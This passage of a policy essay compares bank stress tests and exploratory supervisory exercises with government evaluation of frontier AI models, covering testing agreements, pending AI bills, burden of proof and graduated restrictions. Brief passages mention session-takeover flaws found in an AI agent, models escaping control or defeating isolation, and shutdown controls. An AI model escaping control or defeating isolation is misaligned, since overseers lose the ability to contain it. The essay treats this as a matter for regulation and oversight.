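Developers would still need a way to appeal a binding verdict. The evaluator could retire every task that contributed to a failing result and show it to the developer immediately, so that the developer could argue that the grading was wrong. The evaluator would then have to write replacements, which may take weeks of expert work for complicated agent tasks. That is a reason to keep a reserve of unused tasks from the start.

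Barr's warning about disclosure matters more for some parts of such a plan than for others. An evaluator that releases a question too early can write another, but a published method is much harder to replace because the evaluator would need a different way of measuring the same danger. So the government should first publish the thresholds, which banks have always been able to see, and then ask for comments on an outline of the method before publishing the details.

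## Starting with exercises that carry no consequences

A government can try out a method on real firms before attaching consequences to the results. Bank supervisors do this in exploratory exercises, which they run to learn about a risk without imposing requirements based on any firm's result. The main American stress test carried consequences from the start because it began with the SCAP, which had to deal with a crisis already under way. Supervisors later used exploratory exercises for dangers they did not yet know how to measure, such as climate change and cyberattacks. AI evaluators face a similar measurement problem.

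Firms are likely to be more candid when a bad answer has no consequences. A bank that could be barred from paying billions in dividends will show its best figures and dispute the supervisor's assumptions. In an exploratory exercise, the same bank might admit that it doesn't know where its customers' factories are. Supervisors can also try scenarios that would be hard to defend as the basis for a capital requirement, and American supervisors run less risk of a lawsuit. Both sides get practice, and the supervisor finds out which data the firms lack before anything depends on that data.

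### The Bank of England's climate exercise

In June 2021 the Bank of England asked seven large banks and building societies, along with major insurers, to estimate their losses from climate change over 30 years, about ten times the period an ordinary stress test covers. It gave them three scenarios. In the first, governments act early, and the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide rises from about $30 to nearly $900 by 2050. In the second, they wait ten years and then act abruptly, which causes a short recession. In the third, they take no further action, and the world ends up 3.3°C warmer than before industrialisation.

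According to the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022), climate-related losses would reduce firms' annual profits by around 10–15% on average. If action on climate change came late, the banks projected about £110 billion of extra loan losses. These estimates were very rough. When firms assessed the same corporate customers, the highest loss rates were on average about ten times the lowest. The Bank's staff thought the increase in British insurers' losses could be up to four times what the insurers had projected.

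The more useful findings were about how the firms would respond. If governments took no further action, insurers planned to charge far more to cover houses at risk of flooding, which could leave about 7% of the households they insured without cover. Banks planned to lend less against such houses. A test that measured only capital would not have shown these effects on customers, because the firms' responses would protect their own finances.

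The Bank announced that it would not use the exercise to set capital requirements, because it had not tried to measure the full effect on capital and was still studying whether the capital rules should change at all. The tenfold gap was another good reason. If capital had depended on these estimates, a bank that expected to lose 20% of a loan would have needed far more capital than one that expected to lose 2% of the same loan, which would have penalized the more cautious bank. The Bank did plan to use the findings to judge how well each firm was meeting the climate risk expectations it had set in 2019, so a poor answer could still bring a firm more attention from its supervisor.

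### The system-wide exercise

An ordinary stress test treats each bank separately, so it can't show what happens when one firm's plan for a crisis depends on another firm's help. In June 2023 the Bank of England launched an exercise to study this with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds. The scenario was a geopolitical shock that hit markets for ten working days and brought down a hedge fund. In the first round, the non-banks described what they would do each day and why, and the banks described how they would treat their clients. The Bank compared the answers, made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' combined responses, and asked them again.

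The Bank of England (2024) reported that firms' answers conflicted. Non-banks faced about £94 billion in demands for extra collateral. They could meet most of these with assets they already held, but many also expected extra repo loans. The banks could lend more, but generally said they wouldn't. Firms would also try to sell corporate bonds much faster than anyone would buy them.

The Bank of England imposed nothing on individual firms, because it had designed the exercise to find weak points between them. Instead, it drew conclusions for policy, for example that the repo market needed to be more resilient and that regulators needed better data from pension schemes. Some of the results were soon out of date. Hedge funds were net lenders of cash in the repo market for British government bonds on the date the exercise used, in October 2023, but they became large borrowers during 2024. The Bank's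 *System-wide exploratory scenario* page describes a second exercise, launched in December 2025, on private markets, where companies raise money outside the public exchanges.

### The ECB's cyber test

In January 2024 the ECB asked 109 banks to suppose that a cyberattack had got past all their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. All of them answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. A sample of 28 also had to actually recover their IT systems, prove that the recovery had worked, and receive a visit from supervisors.

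The ECB (2024) concluded that banks had plans for responding to an attack but needed to improve them. The results did not affect Pillar 2 Guidance, the extra capital that the ECB expects of each bank, because the exercise wasn't about capital. A capital penalty would have added little, since more capital would not repair a backup that doesn't work. The results did inform the ECB's yearly review of each bank. Supervisors also gave every bank individual feedback and promised to follow it up, and some banks had already fixed problems by the time the exercise ended. Of the banking exercises, this one is the most like AI red-teaming, where the main product is a list of flaws to fix.

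### The Federal Reserve's trials

The Federal Reserve has used exploratory scenarios, which don't affect capital requirements, to look at risks outside its main test. Barr, who would separate the main test from capital requirements too, suggests scenarios such as a recession with high inflation or the failure of large non-bank trading partners. In 2024, a year after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the Federal Reserve examined what would happen if banks suddenly had to pay much more for their deposits. According to BankersOnline, the banks' combined capital ratio would fall by 2.7 percentage points in a more severe recession and by 1.1 points in a milder one. In two other scenarios, five large hedge funds failed, and the biggest trading banks lost between $70 billion and $85 billion.

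The Federal Reserve's *Purpose of an Exploratory Analysis* (2024) states that the analysis did not affect capital requirements, and the published results cover only the banks as a group. A combined result can hide the loss of all of one bank's capital. If the capital ratios of 19 banks of equal size each fell by 2 percentage points and a twentieth bank's fell by 16, enough to wipe out the invented bank with its 12% ratio, the average fall would also be 2.7 points. Investors and depositors can't see the individual figures that supervisors can.

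The Federal Reserve's *Exploratory Analysis of Risks to the Banking System* (2025) describes two shocks that the Fed tried that year. One hit the non-bank firms that borrow from banks, and in the other, each bank's five largest equity hedge fund clients defaulted. The rules of September 2026 then added a second market shock to the main test. An idea seems to have moved from a trial into a binding test, though the trials may have had little to do with the change.

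The Federal Reserve's 2023 climate pilot was a separate exercise with six of the largest American banks. The banks estimated how a severe storm would affect their property loans over a year, and how a move to cleaner energy would affect their loans over ten years. The Federal Reserve attached no consequences for capital or supervision and made no loss estimates of its own. The banks' methods differed widely. Some simulated thousands of hurricanes, while others designed a single storm to hit places where they had many loans. Most banks thought the energy scenarios were too orderly to count as a stress, according to the Federal Reserve's *Pilot CSA Exercise Insights*.

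No binding rule followed, and American regulators soon gave up much of their other work on climate risk. In January 2025 the Federal Reserve left an international network of central banks that studies the subject, saying that the network's work had spread beyond the Federal Reserve's legal mandate (BNN Bloomberg, *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Global Climate Coalition*, 2025). Later that year the federal bank regulators withdrew their 2023 principles on climate risk. One of them, the OCC (2025), said that existing standards already required banks to manage all their material risks. Neither explanation relied on what the six banks had found.

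### Weak effort and trials without an end

A firm may do the minimum when nothing is at stake. The climate pilot gives some reason to suspect this. Most of the banks put adjusted inputs into their existing credit models and relied partly on outside vendors whose models they could not properly check. The Federal Reserve also let them use models that nobody had fully validated, provided they didn't also use them in their ordinary business. But all this could equally be because the task was hard, as the banks lacked basic data on buildings and insurance. Most of them also did more than the Federal Reserve required, for example by estimating the damage to local economies.

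A supervisor can judge firms' effort better if it has its own estimate. The Bank of England had one for the insurers and could see that their answers might be far too optimistic. The Federal Reserve had nothing to compare with the six banks' answers.

Even when a trial carries no consequences, firms know that a supervisor may later base rules on what it reveals. A firm that would lose from such rules therefore has a reason to be less candid, and to make the danger look small or impossible to measure.

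A trial can also go on indefinitely in place of a decision. This can happen when officials postpone a rule until the trial is over, but nobody has said what would end it. Repeating an exercise to learn about something new, as the Bank of England is doing with private markets, is reasonable. The American climate pilot had an end, but it was designed to study banks' methods, so it could not show whether binding rules were justified, and its results gave neither side much evidence when the politics changed.

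### Government testing of AI models

Government testing of AI models in Britain and the United States is still mostly at this exploratory stage, because developers take part by agreement and both sides are still learning how to test. The first American agreements, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, gave the government access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the government had renegotiated both agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

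CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

NIST credits the agreements with "voluntary product improvements" but lists none. OpenAI described some in September 2025. CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also strengthened its protections against biological misuse in response to more than a dozen reports of weaknesses from the UK institute.

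These improvements are worth having, but they were also in OpenAI's interest, since no company wants criminals to take over its customers' computers. A developer has much less reason to act on a finding that its model is too dangerous to release, because doing so would cost it sales. A record of fixed flaws is therefore weak evidence of how developers would respond to findings that are more expensive to act on.

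The American testing body has also been unstable. Axios reported that one director was pushed out after four days. After Executive Order 14409, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported doubts about whether CAISI could still share its findings with the public. By November 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

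In July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). Developers may be less frank, and less willing to hand over a model without safeguards, if the results could reach officials who make such decisions.

### The request of September 2026

In late September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes one explanation for the request, "because they're American companies". The White House also wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the developers shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic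 To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carried Reuters' account of the story. That concern is reasonable if a model is very good at finding flaws in software. But the request may not fully explain why Anthropic did not submit a model to the institute, because Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that this was the second time within a month.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays the Telegraph's description of the original request, which was that developers not share new models with the institute at all before release. That would prevent the British testers from finding problems while they are still easy to fix, whereas letting American agencies test first would only delay the British tests. Neither the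 companies nor the president's representatives immediately commented, so both the request and the reversal are known from press reports.

The reported restriction lasted only a few weeks, but the institute had no power to stop it. In practice, a tester that relies on voluntary access may need consent from the developer's government as well as from the developer. Gaps in access also make a trial less useful as research. If the institute misses one model in a series and the next is much more capable, it can't tell when the jump happened unless it tests the missing model after release.

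The administration may also require incident reports before it requires tests. Two days before the Telegraph's story, the president's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

### What to settle before a trial begins

A trial needs a deadline for a decision as well as for its report. The Bank of England's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* gave May 2022 as the expected publication date for the climate results, and the Bank met it, but nobody had to make a decision about capital that month. A government could run an AI trial for 18 months and then be required to announce whether it will make testing compulsory, extend the trial once or stop. The law should also specify what happens if the government makes no decision. A developer that dislikes testing would gain from delay if the agreements lapsed, but would have a reason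 to help finish the work on time if compulsory access began automatically.

The government should state in advance what evidence would justify each binding rule, which will differ from rule to rule. A pass mark requires measurements that other people can repeat. Suppose the limit on a set of hacking tasks is 40%, and two competent teams with equal access score the same model at 30% and 50%. Whether the model passes then depends on who tested it, so the government should wait to set a pass mark. British firms' loss estimates, which differed tenfold, would not be consistent enough to support one.

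Compulsory access can be justified without precise scores, for example if testers keep finding serious flaws that developers have missed, or if a developer withholds a model when testers most need it. On those grounds, the case for compulsory access is already fairly strong, but most pass marks are still hard to justify. However, a developer that now voluntarily hands over a version of its model without safeguards might offer only the legal minimum once a law applies. The law would therefore have to specify how deep the access must be, and the trial is a good time to find out how much testers need.

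Effort standards should cover both developers and testers. Developers would provide a version of the model without safeguards, enough computing power and an engineer to answer questions. Testers would make a minimum number of attempts at each task and record them all. The Federal Reserve was right to accept rough models in a first attempt, but standards should be higher in a second round. The ECB's method is also worth copying, because a bank that has to restore its systems can't rely on well-written answers to a questionnaire. The ECB could do this for only about a quarter of its banks, but there are so few frontier developers that a government could do it for all of them.

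Developers need protection if their results are to be candid, and limiting how the government may use those results would be more effective than hiding names. For example, the government could promise not to fine a developer or cancel its contracts because of anything learned in the trial, and to keep the results away from officials who decide who may use the model. The Federal Reserve published its pilot's results without details of individual banks, as CREFC's *Fed Summarizes Bank Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) noted. Hiding names won't be enough for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a description of what a model did will often identify it.

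The promise needs an exception for immediate danger, because no government would stay silent about a model that was about to help somebody build a weapon. Without clear limits, though, a government could invoke the exception so often that the promise meant little. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately and gives it a fixed time, often 90 days, to repair the flaw before publishing. An AI trial could set a similar period in advance, with a much shorter one for the worst findings, and name the official who decides which findings those are.

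## Attaching consequences to results

After a trial period, a government has to decide what happens to a firm that gets a bad result. The Federal Reserve at first approved or rejected each bank's plans to pay its shareholders. Since 2020 it has instead relied on a capital requirement that rises with the bank's projected losses. The American proposals for AI focus on the power to block a model, which is a harsher penalty than a bank faces for a poor stress test.

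### Objections to capital plans

Under CCAR, the yearly review that began in 2011, each large bank sent the Federal Reserve a capital plan that included its proposed dividends and share buybacks. The Federal Reserve then assumed that the crisis struck and the bank still paid its shareholders as planned. Tarullo explains that a bank therefore had to "pre-fund" two years of payouts by starting with enough capital to cover both them and its losses.

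The invented bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 8.4% in the scenario. That is 3.9 percentage points above the 4.5% minimum the Federal Reserve eventually settled on, so the bank could have paid out up to $19.5 billion over the two years. If it had planned to pay out $20 billion, the Federal Reserve would have issued a quantitative objection, and the bank would have had to submit a smaller plan.

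The Federal Reserve could also object on qualitative grounds, based on how well the bank measured its risks and planned its capital. Tarullo traces this power to what regulators found during the SCAP, when many of the largest banks needed days to calculate how much they could lose to a single important trading partner across their businesses. Such a bank might survive the official scenario and still be ruined by a crisis the scenario did not cover. After a qualitative objection, a bank could not buy back shares or raise its dividend until it had fixed the problem and submitted a new plan.

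| Year | Plans reviewed | Objections over capital | Objections over planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 2014 | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| 2015 | 31 | 0 | 2 |
| 2016 | 33 | 0 | 2 |
| 2017 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 35 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 12 objections were about planning, and eight of those ten went to American subsidiaries of foreign banks. Santander's American subsidiary failed three years in a row. Objections over capital were rare partly because a bank about to fall short could reduce its planned payouts once before the Federal Reserve announced its decision. In 2012, before banks had this option, four of 19 fell below a capital minimum when the Federal Reserve counted their planned payouts.

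Citigroup failed in both ways. In 2012 its planned payouts would have taken it just below the minimum, then 5%. In 2014 it had enough capital, and asked to raise its quarterly dividend from one cent a share to five and buy back $6.4 billion of shares. The Federal Reserve objected because Citigroup could not adequately project revenue and losses for important parts of its global business, and because its own scenarios did not cover all its activities. Supervisors had already told the bank about some of these problems. Citigroup kept its dividend at one cent, and a year later the Federal Reserve accepted a plan with the five-cent dividend and a larger buyback.

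The penalty made Citigroup's shareholders wait about a year and did not endanger the bank. That is probably why the Federal Reserve could use it against one of the country's largest banks over a technical matter like scenario design. The Federal Reserve was lenient in other cases too. Tarullo recalls that in the early years a few banks would have fallen below a minimum even with no payouts, and the Federal Reserve still let them pay the previous year's dividend while they kept most of their earnings.

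### Why the qualitative objection went

Barr recounts that banks complained the qualitative assessment was subjective. The complaint had merit, because a bank can estimate its own capital ratio in a recession but can't calculate whether an examiner will find its planning good enough.

The Federal Reserve limited the qualitative objection starting with the 2019 round, saying that the largest banks had improved their planning. When it introduced the stress capital buffer in 2020, it moved the assessment into ordinary supervisory examinations, where criticism is confidential and does not automatically stop a buyback. The table shows one objection in the last three years, which fits the official reason. But it can't show whether the banks would have improved without the threat of a public refusal, or whether they have kept up the effort since.

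### The stress capital buffer

The buffer replaced a yearly decision with a formula:

stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of planned dividends)

The dividends, like the buffer, are measured as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. If the invented bank plans to pay $2.5 billion of dividends over the year, or 0.5%, its buffer is 3.6 + 0.5 = 4.1%. The buffer is added to the 4.5% minimum, so the bank needs a capital ratio of 8.6%. The eight most systemically important banks must also add a surcharge.

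A bank that drops below its total may stay open and keep lending, but it must pay out less. For the invented bank, the limits are roughly these:

| Capital ratio | Most it may pay out, as a share of recent profits |
|---|---|
| Above 8.6% | No limit from the buffer |
| 7.6% to 8.6% | 60% |
| 6.6% to 7.6% | 40% |
| 5.5% to 6.6% | 20% |
| 4.5% to 5.5% | Nothing |

Under CCAR, a better result already let a bank pay out more, so describing the change as "from pass or fail to graduated" overstates it. The main difference is that the limits now apply all year to the capital the bank actually has, and they take effect automatically, without a vote.

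The new formula also counts fewer payouts. Suppose the invented bank wants to buy back $4 billion of shares a year in addition to paying its dividends. Under CCAR, it would have had to pre-fund two years of both, or $13 billion (2.6%), and so start with a ratio of 10.7%. Under the buffer it needs 8.6%, which is $10.5 billion less capital. According to Tarullo, the surcharges offset such reductions for the eight largest banks, but regional banks with more than $100 billion in assets ended up with lower requirements.

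The 2.5% floor limits how far a test that misses a danger can lower a bank's requirement. If the invented bank's ratio fell by only one point in a mild scenario, its buffer would still be 2.5%.

From 2028 the Federal Reserve will average each bank's two latest test results, partly to make requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). Suppose the invented bank's ratio falls by 2.2 points in its next test, after falling by 3.6 points in the previous one. Its buffer would drop from 4.1% to 2.7% if only the new result counted. Averaging the two falls gives 2.9 points, so with the same dividends the buffer would be 3.4%. The bank would therefore hold $3.5 billion more than the new result alone would require.

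For a bank that is getting riskier, averaging instead sets the requirement too low. If the two results had come in the opposite order, the bank would hold 3.4% when its latest test called for 4.1%. Banks' risks go up and down, so these errors may even out over time. But AI models have mostly become more capable with each generation, so an average of the last two models' scores would nearly always understate the danger of the newer one.

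### Guidance instead of a pass mark

The EU-wide test has had no pass mark since 2016. Each bank's supervisor uses the results in a yearly review. The ECB sorts large eurozone banks into four groups according to how far their capital ratios fell in the test, and each group has a range for Pillar 2 Guidance, the extra capital the ECB expects. Supervisors choose a figure within the range and can allow for what the test missed, such as a business the bank has since sold. The guidance has recently averaged a little over 1% of risk-weighted assets. European banks also hold a fixed buffer of 2.5%. The United States replaced its fixed buffer with the stress capital buffer, so total buffers under the two systems can be similar.

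The guidance isn't legally binding. A bank that drops below it faces questions and closer supervision, but no automatic limit on dividends. The ECB treats poor data or weak models as evidence of bad governance, however, and can raise the bank's binding requirement in response. This power is similar to the qualitative objection that the Federal Reserve gave up.

An evaluator with rough measurements has good reason to prefer guidance, because supervisors can correct an obviously unreasonable result without rewriting a formula. But guidance works only if supervisors are willing to insist on it, and the European auditors found too little of that willingness when they examined how the EBA used its powers.

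### Barr's proposal to separate the two

Barr would cut the link between the American test and the capital requirement. The test would continue, with several scenarios a year and published results for each bank, but supervisors would use it to find weaknesses. He argues this would also remove the legal reason to publish the models and scenarios for comment.

A general rule would then set the buffers. Barr thinks 2.5% is probably right for most banks outside the systemically important group. Those with large trading operations need more, and he suggests tying their requirement to the risks in their trading books. If the tests kept showing that the buffers were too high or too low, the board could revise the rule through notice and comment.

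Under a flat rule, the invented bank's buffer would fall from 4.1% to 2.5%, a reduction of $8 billion. Adding a trading requirement equal to its projected trading losses, 1.6% of risk-weighted assets, would happen to restore the full 4.1%. But a second bank with the same projected fall in capital, all of it from credit cards, would have no trading requirement and would need only the same 2.5% buffer as a bank with much safer loans. Barr accepts this drawback. He would let the board impose individual requirements in exceptional cases, as British supervisors can, though each would need its own justification.

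Tarullo leans towards the same proposal, "albeit quite reluctantly", and adds another drawback. If no capital were at stake, senior people at the banks and the Federal Reserve would probably pay less attention to the test, and its quality might decline. In the proposal's favour, he notes that the tie to capital seems to have made the Federal Reserve slower to use stress testing when the pandemic struck in 2020, even though the test was first created for an emergency. He also expects that under the proposal, requirements would vary less with the party in the White House.

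The case for separating requirements from test results is strongest where tests are least accurate, so it is stronger for AI than for banks. A government could require the same basic safeguards of every frontier developer and use evaluations to decide where to investigate further. But this separation would also have a larger downside for AI, because frontier models differ far more in how dangerous they are than big banks do in how much they would lose under stress.

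### What can follow from a bad AI result

For now, most consequences come from the developers' own policies, which they apply themselves and can revise at will. State laws do little to change this. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the developer's documents are not enough or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including the source code. If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that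 refuses access or ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Before it does so, it must tell the developer what it has found and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

The most detailed US text is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this means a risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, serious misconduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A provisional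 order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

The fine for defying such an order is up to $10 million a day. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. The American fine, at its maximum rate, would reach that amount after 150 days. The American bill also makes wilful violations a crime.

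Two newer proposals are stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capability. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also promises civil penalties and due process.

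Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the bill's trigger as a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The figures are almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's bill a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

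| Source of the consequence | Trigger | Who decides | Who must prove the case | Appeal | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own policies | Model reaches the developer's threshold | The developer | Nobody outside has a say | None for outsiders | In use |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the act, or serious concern after an evaluation | European Commission | The Commission | EU courts | In force |
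| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | The Secretary | Hearing, then federal courts | In a House committee; Trahan has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Regulator in the Commerce Department | In effect, the developer | Ordinary court review, unless the law limits it | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal standards not met, or unacceptable danger | Commerce Secretary | In effect, the developer on standards and the government in an emergency | Ordinary court review, unless the law limits it | Discussion draft |
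| Anthropic's bill | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge | The government | Higher courts | Draft; Anthropic is revising it |

None of the American proposals is law, and sponsors must reintroduce any bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Of the three congressional proposals, only the SAFE AI Act formally has supporters from both parties. Most of the act would take effect 18 months after passage, but its emergency powers would start almost at once. The administration has acted without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

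### Who has to prove the danger

Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than how large a disaster the law specifies. Suppose thorough testing leaves about a 30% chance that a model would give real help with a biological weapon. The developer couldn't show that the model was safe, and the government couldn't show that a catastrophe was imminent, so whether the developer could release the model would depend on which of them had to prove its case. Evidence this uncertain is normal in AI testing, as the wide range in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues showed.

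Bank supervisors avoid the problem because their estimate stands unless someone shows it is wrong. The invented bank must hold its 4.1% even if its own model produces a figure of 3%. A mistake by the supervisor is tolerable because the bank's owners lose some profit and the bank carries on. Wrongly refusing to let a developer release a model could harm the developer far more and deprive its customers of the model's benefits.

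Each side should probably have to prove the part it is better able to prove. The developer has the model, the staff and the records, so it is reasonable to make it show that it ran the required tests with the required effort. But nobody can prove that a model is safe in every respect, and a law requiring such proof would let officials refuse any model they chose. If the government wants to restrict a model that has passed the required tests, it should have to say why.

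The word "imminent" creates another problem. A stress test makes a bank hold capital against a recession that nobody expects soon. If supervisors had to show that a run was imminent, they would usually act too late. An evaluation similarly shows what a model could help someone do, but it rarely shows that anyone is about to do it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". A court might decide that a model able to help terrorists today presents a risk today, even if nobody knows of a plot. Anthropic's wording seems less open to that reading.

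*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft AI bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), other safety advocates made the same complaint, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill. Anthropic's spokesperson had defended the bill's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

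Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and then has to defend the order quickly. This suits emergencies better than going to a judge first, because a court needs time and a dangerous model can do harm in the meantime. There is still a serious argument for going to a judge first. An official who can stop a model without a judge's approval can also use the threat to favour one company over another, and the administration was already deciding in July 2026 which companies could use certain new models. The Act's time limits force officials to keep explaining themselves. To keep a model off the market for a year, the Secretary would need a provisional order and four final ones, even though the model's abilities would not have changed.

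### A gap between advice and a ban

Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the July bill, also has a milder track. It requires each of the largest developers to hire a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about them. The assessor then has seven days to judge whether the response is enough, and the government receives that opinion. Officials can order an extra assessment to check a finding or after a serious incident.

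This is the closest thing in the American proposals to a qualitative objection, and AI needs one. For eleven months, Anthropic's biology filters were not running on conversations with contractors, and no test score for the model would have revealed this. But a developer can meet these deadlines by answering every recommendation with an inadequate plan. It can then expect an unfavourable report and perhaps another assessment, but the Secretary can impose restrictions only if the risk becomes imminent and catastrophic. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the July bill, describes the result as a government that can see a lot but "still only act on large events".

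Citigroup's problems in 2014 were too serious for another letter but not nearly serious enough to close the bank. An AI law could handle similar cases by barring a developer from expanding access to a model until an assessor accepted the developer's corrections. Existing customers would keep the service they had, much as Citigroup's shareholders kept their one-cent dividend.

### What can be graduated

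A government can adjust its requirements in steps. It can demand stronger protection against theft of the model, limit who may use it, require closer monitoring of its users, or order more tests. Even the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can be limited to particular users or purposes, or to use without a specified safeguard, and each order must state what would end it.

The steps for a test of hacking ability might look like this, using invented numbers. The score is the top of the evaluator's range, so that uncertainty counts against the developer.

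| Share of hacking tasks completed | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | Release the model with basic monitoring |
| 20% to 40% | Release it, look for suspicious accounts and repeat the test after three months |
| 40% to 60% | Serve only customers whose identity it has checked |
| Above 60% | Serve only named organisations that defend important systems |

Graduated consequences are attractive because less depends on any one limit. If a single limit of 40% blocked a release worth $2 billion, a developer that scored 41% would gain $2 billion by lowering the score two points, and the evaluator would be under great pressure to find a mistake. Under the scheme in the table, a developer that crossed 40% would lose only its anonymous customers, who might be worth $500 million, so the evaluator could report 41% with less fear of the consequences.

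Unlike the bank formula, the steps would not follow directly from the test result. A bank that loses $18 billion in the test needs $18 billion to replace it, but a hacking score of 45% doesn't show that identity checks are the right safeguard. The evaluator would have to test the checks separately, by asking skilled people to get past them and misuse the model. If they succeeded easily, the model would belong on the next step up, whatever its score.

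A minimum requirement would help, as it does for banks. Governments could require some security and monitoring for every frontier model, however low it scored, because a low score may only mean that the evaluator did not try hard enough.

Some safeguards also take too long to build after a bad result. In 2009 the ten banks that fell short in the SCAP had six months to raise $75 billion, and Barr recalls that nine found private money in time. A developer can restrict access to its own service in hours, but it might need many months to protect a model from a foreign intelligence service, and a thief can take the model in the meantime. The requirement for such security would therefore have to take effect at a score below the one that indicates danger, or depend on a forecast of what the next model will be able to do.

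Partial restrictions also need working controls. In July 2026 Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). A government would want to see these controls work before relying on them, just as the ECB made some banks actually restore their systems.

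### Where only a yes or no will do

Bank regulators sometimes have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to close a bank, but they don't base it on the stress test. A separate American law requires them to step in as a bank's actual capital runs down, and generally to close the bank within 90 days once its equity falls to 2% of its assets. The power to close a bank depends on losses that have already occurred, while the stress test estimates losses that may never happen, so a moderate response to its results is enough.

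AI regulators could copy this division for models that run on a developer's own servers. They would use evaluations to set safeguards, and reserve the power to shut a model down for incidents and for results so bad that no safeguard was credible. If they were too lenient at first, they could tighten the restrictions later.

They can't do that once a developer has published a model's weights. An emergency order under the July bill would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, and would normally cover retrained versions of the model. It would not bind a stranger abroad who had downloaded a copy unaware of the order, and no order could delete that copy. The decision therefore has to be made before publication, based on tests alone, and this is the only decision where the developer should carry most of the burden of proof. The evaluator would also have to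 test what the model can do after retraining.

The refusal can still be narrow. A government could forbid a developer to publish a model's weights but let it offer the model through its own servers, where officials and the developer could monitor how people used it. If nothing alarming happened and attempts to retrain the model for harm kept failing, the developer could apply again.

Internal use requires a yes-or-no decision less often, because a developer can isolate a model from the internet and keep it away from important systems. But if a model might be able to defeat this isolation, Nagaraj and Lee's result about irreversible actions applies, so the developer has to remove that ability or leave the model switched off.

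## Publishing the results

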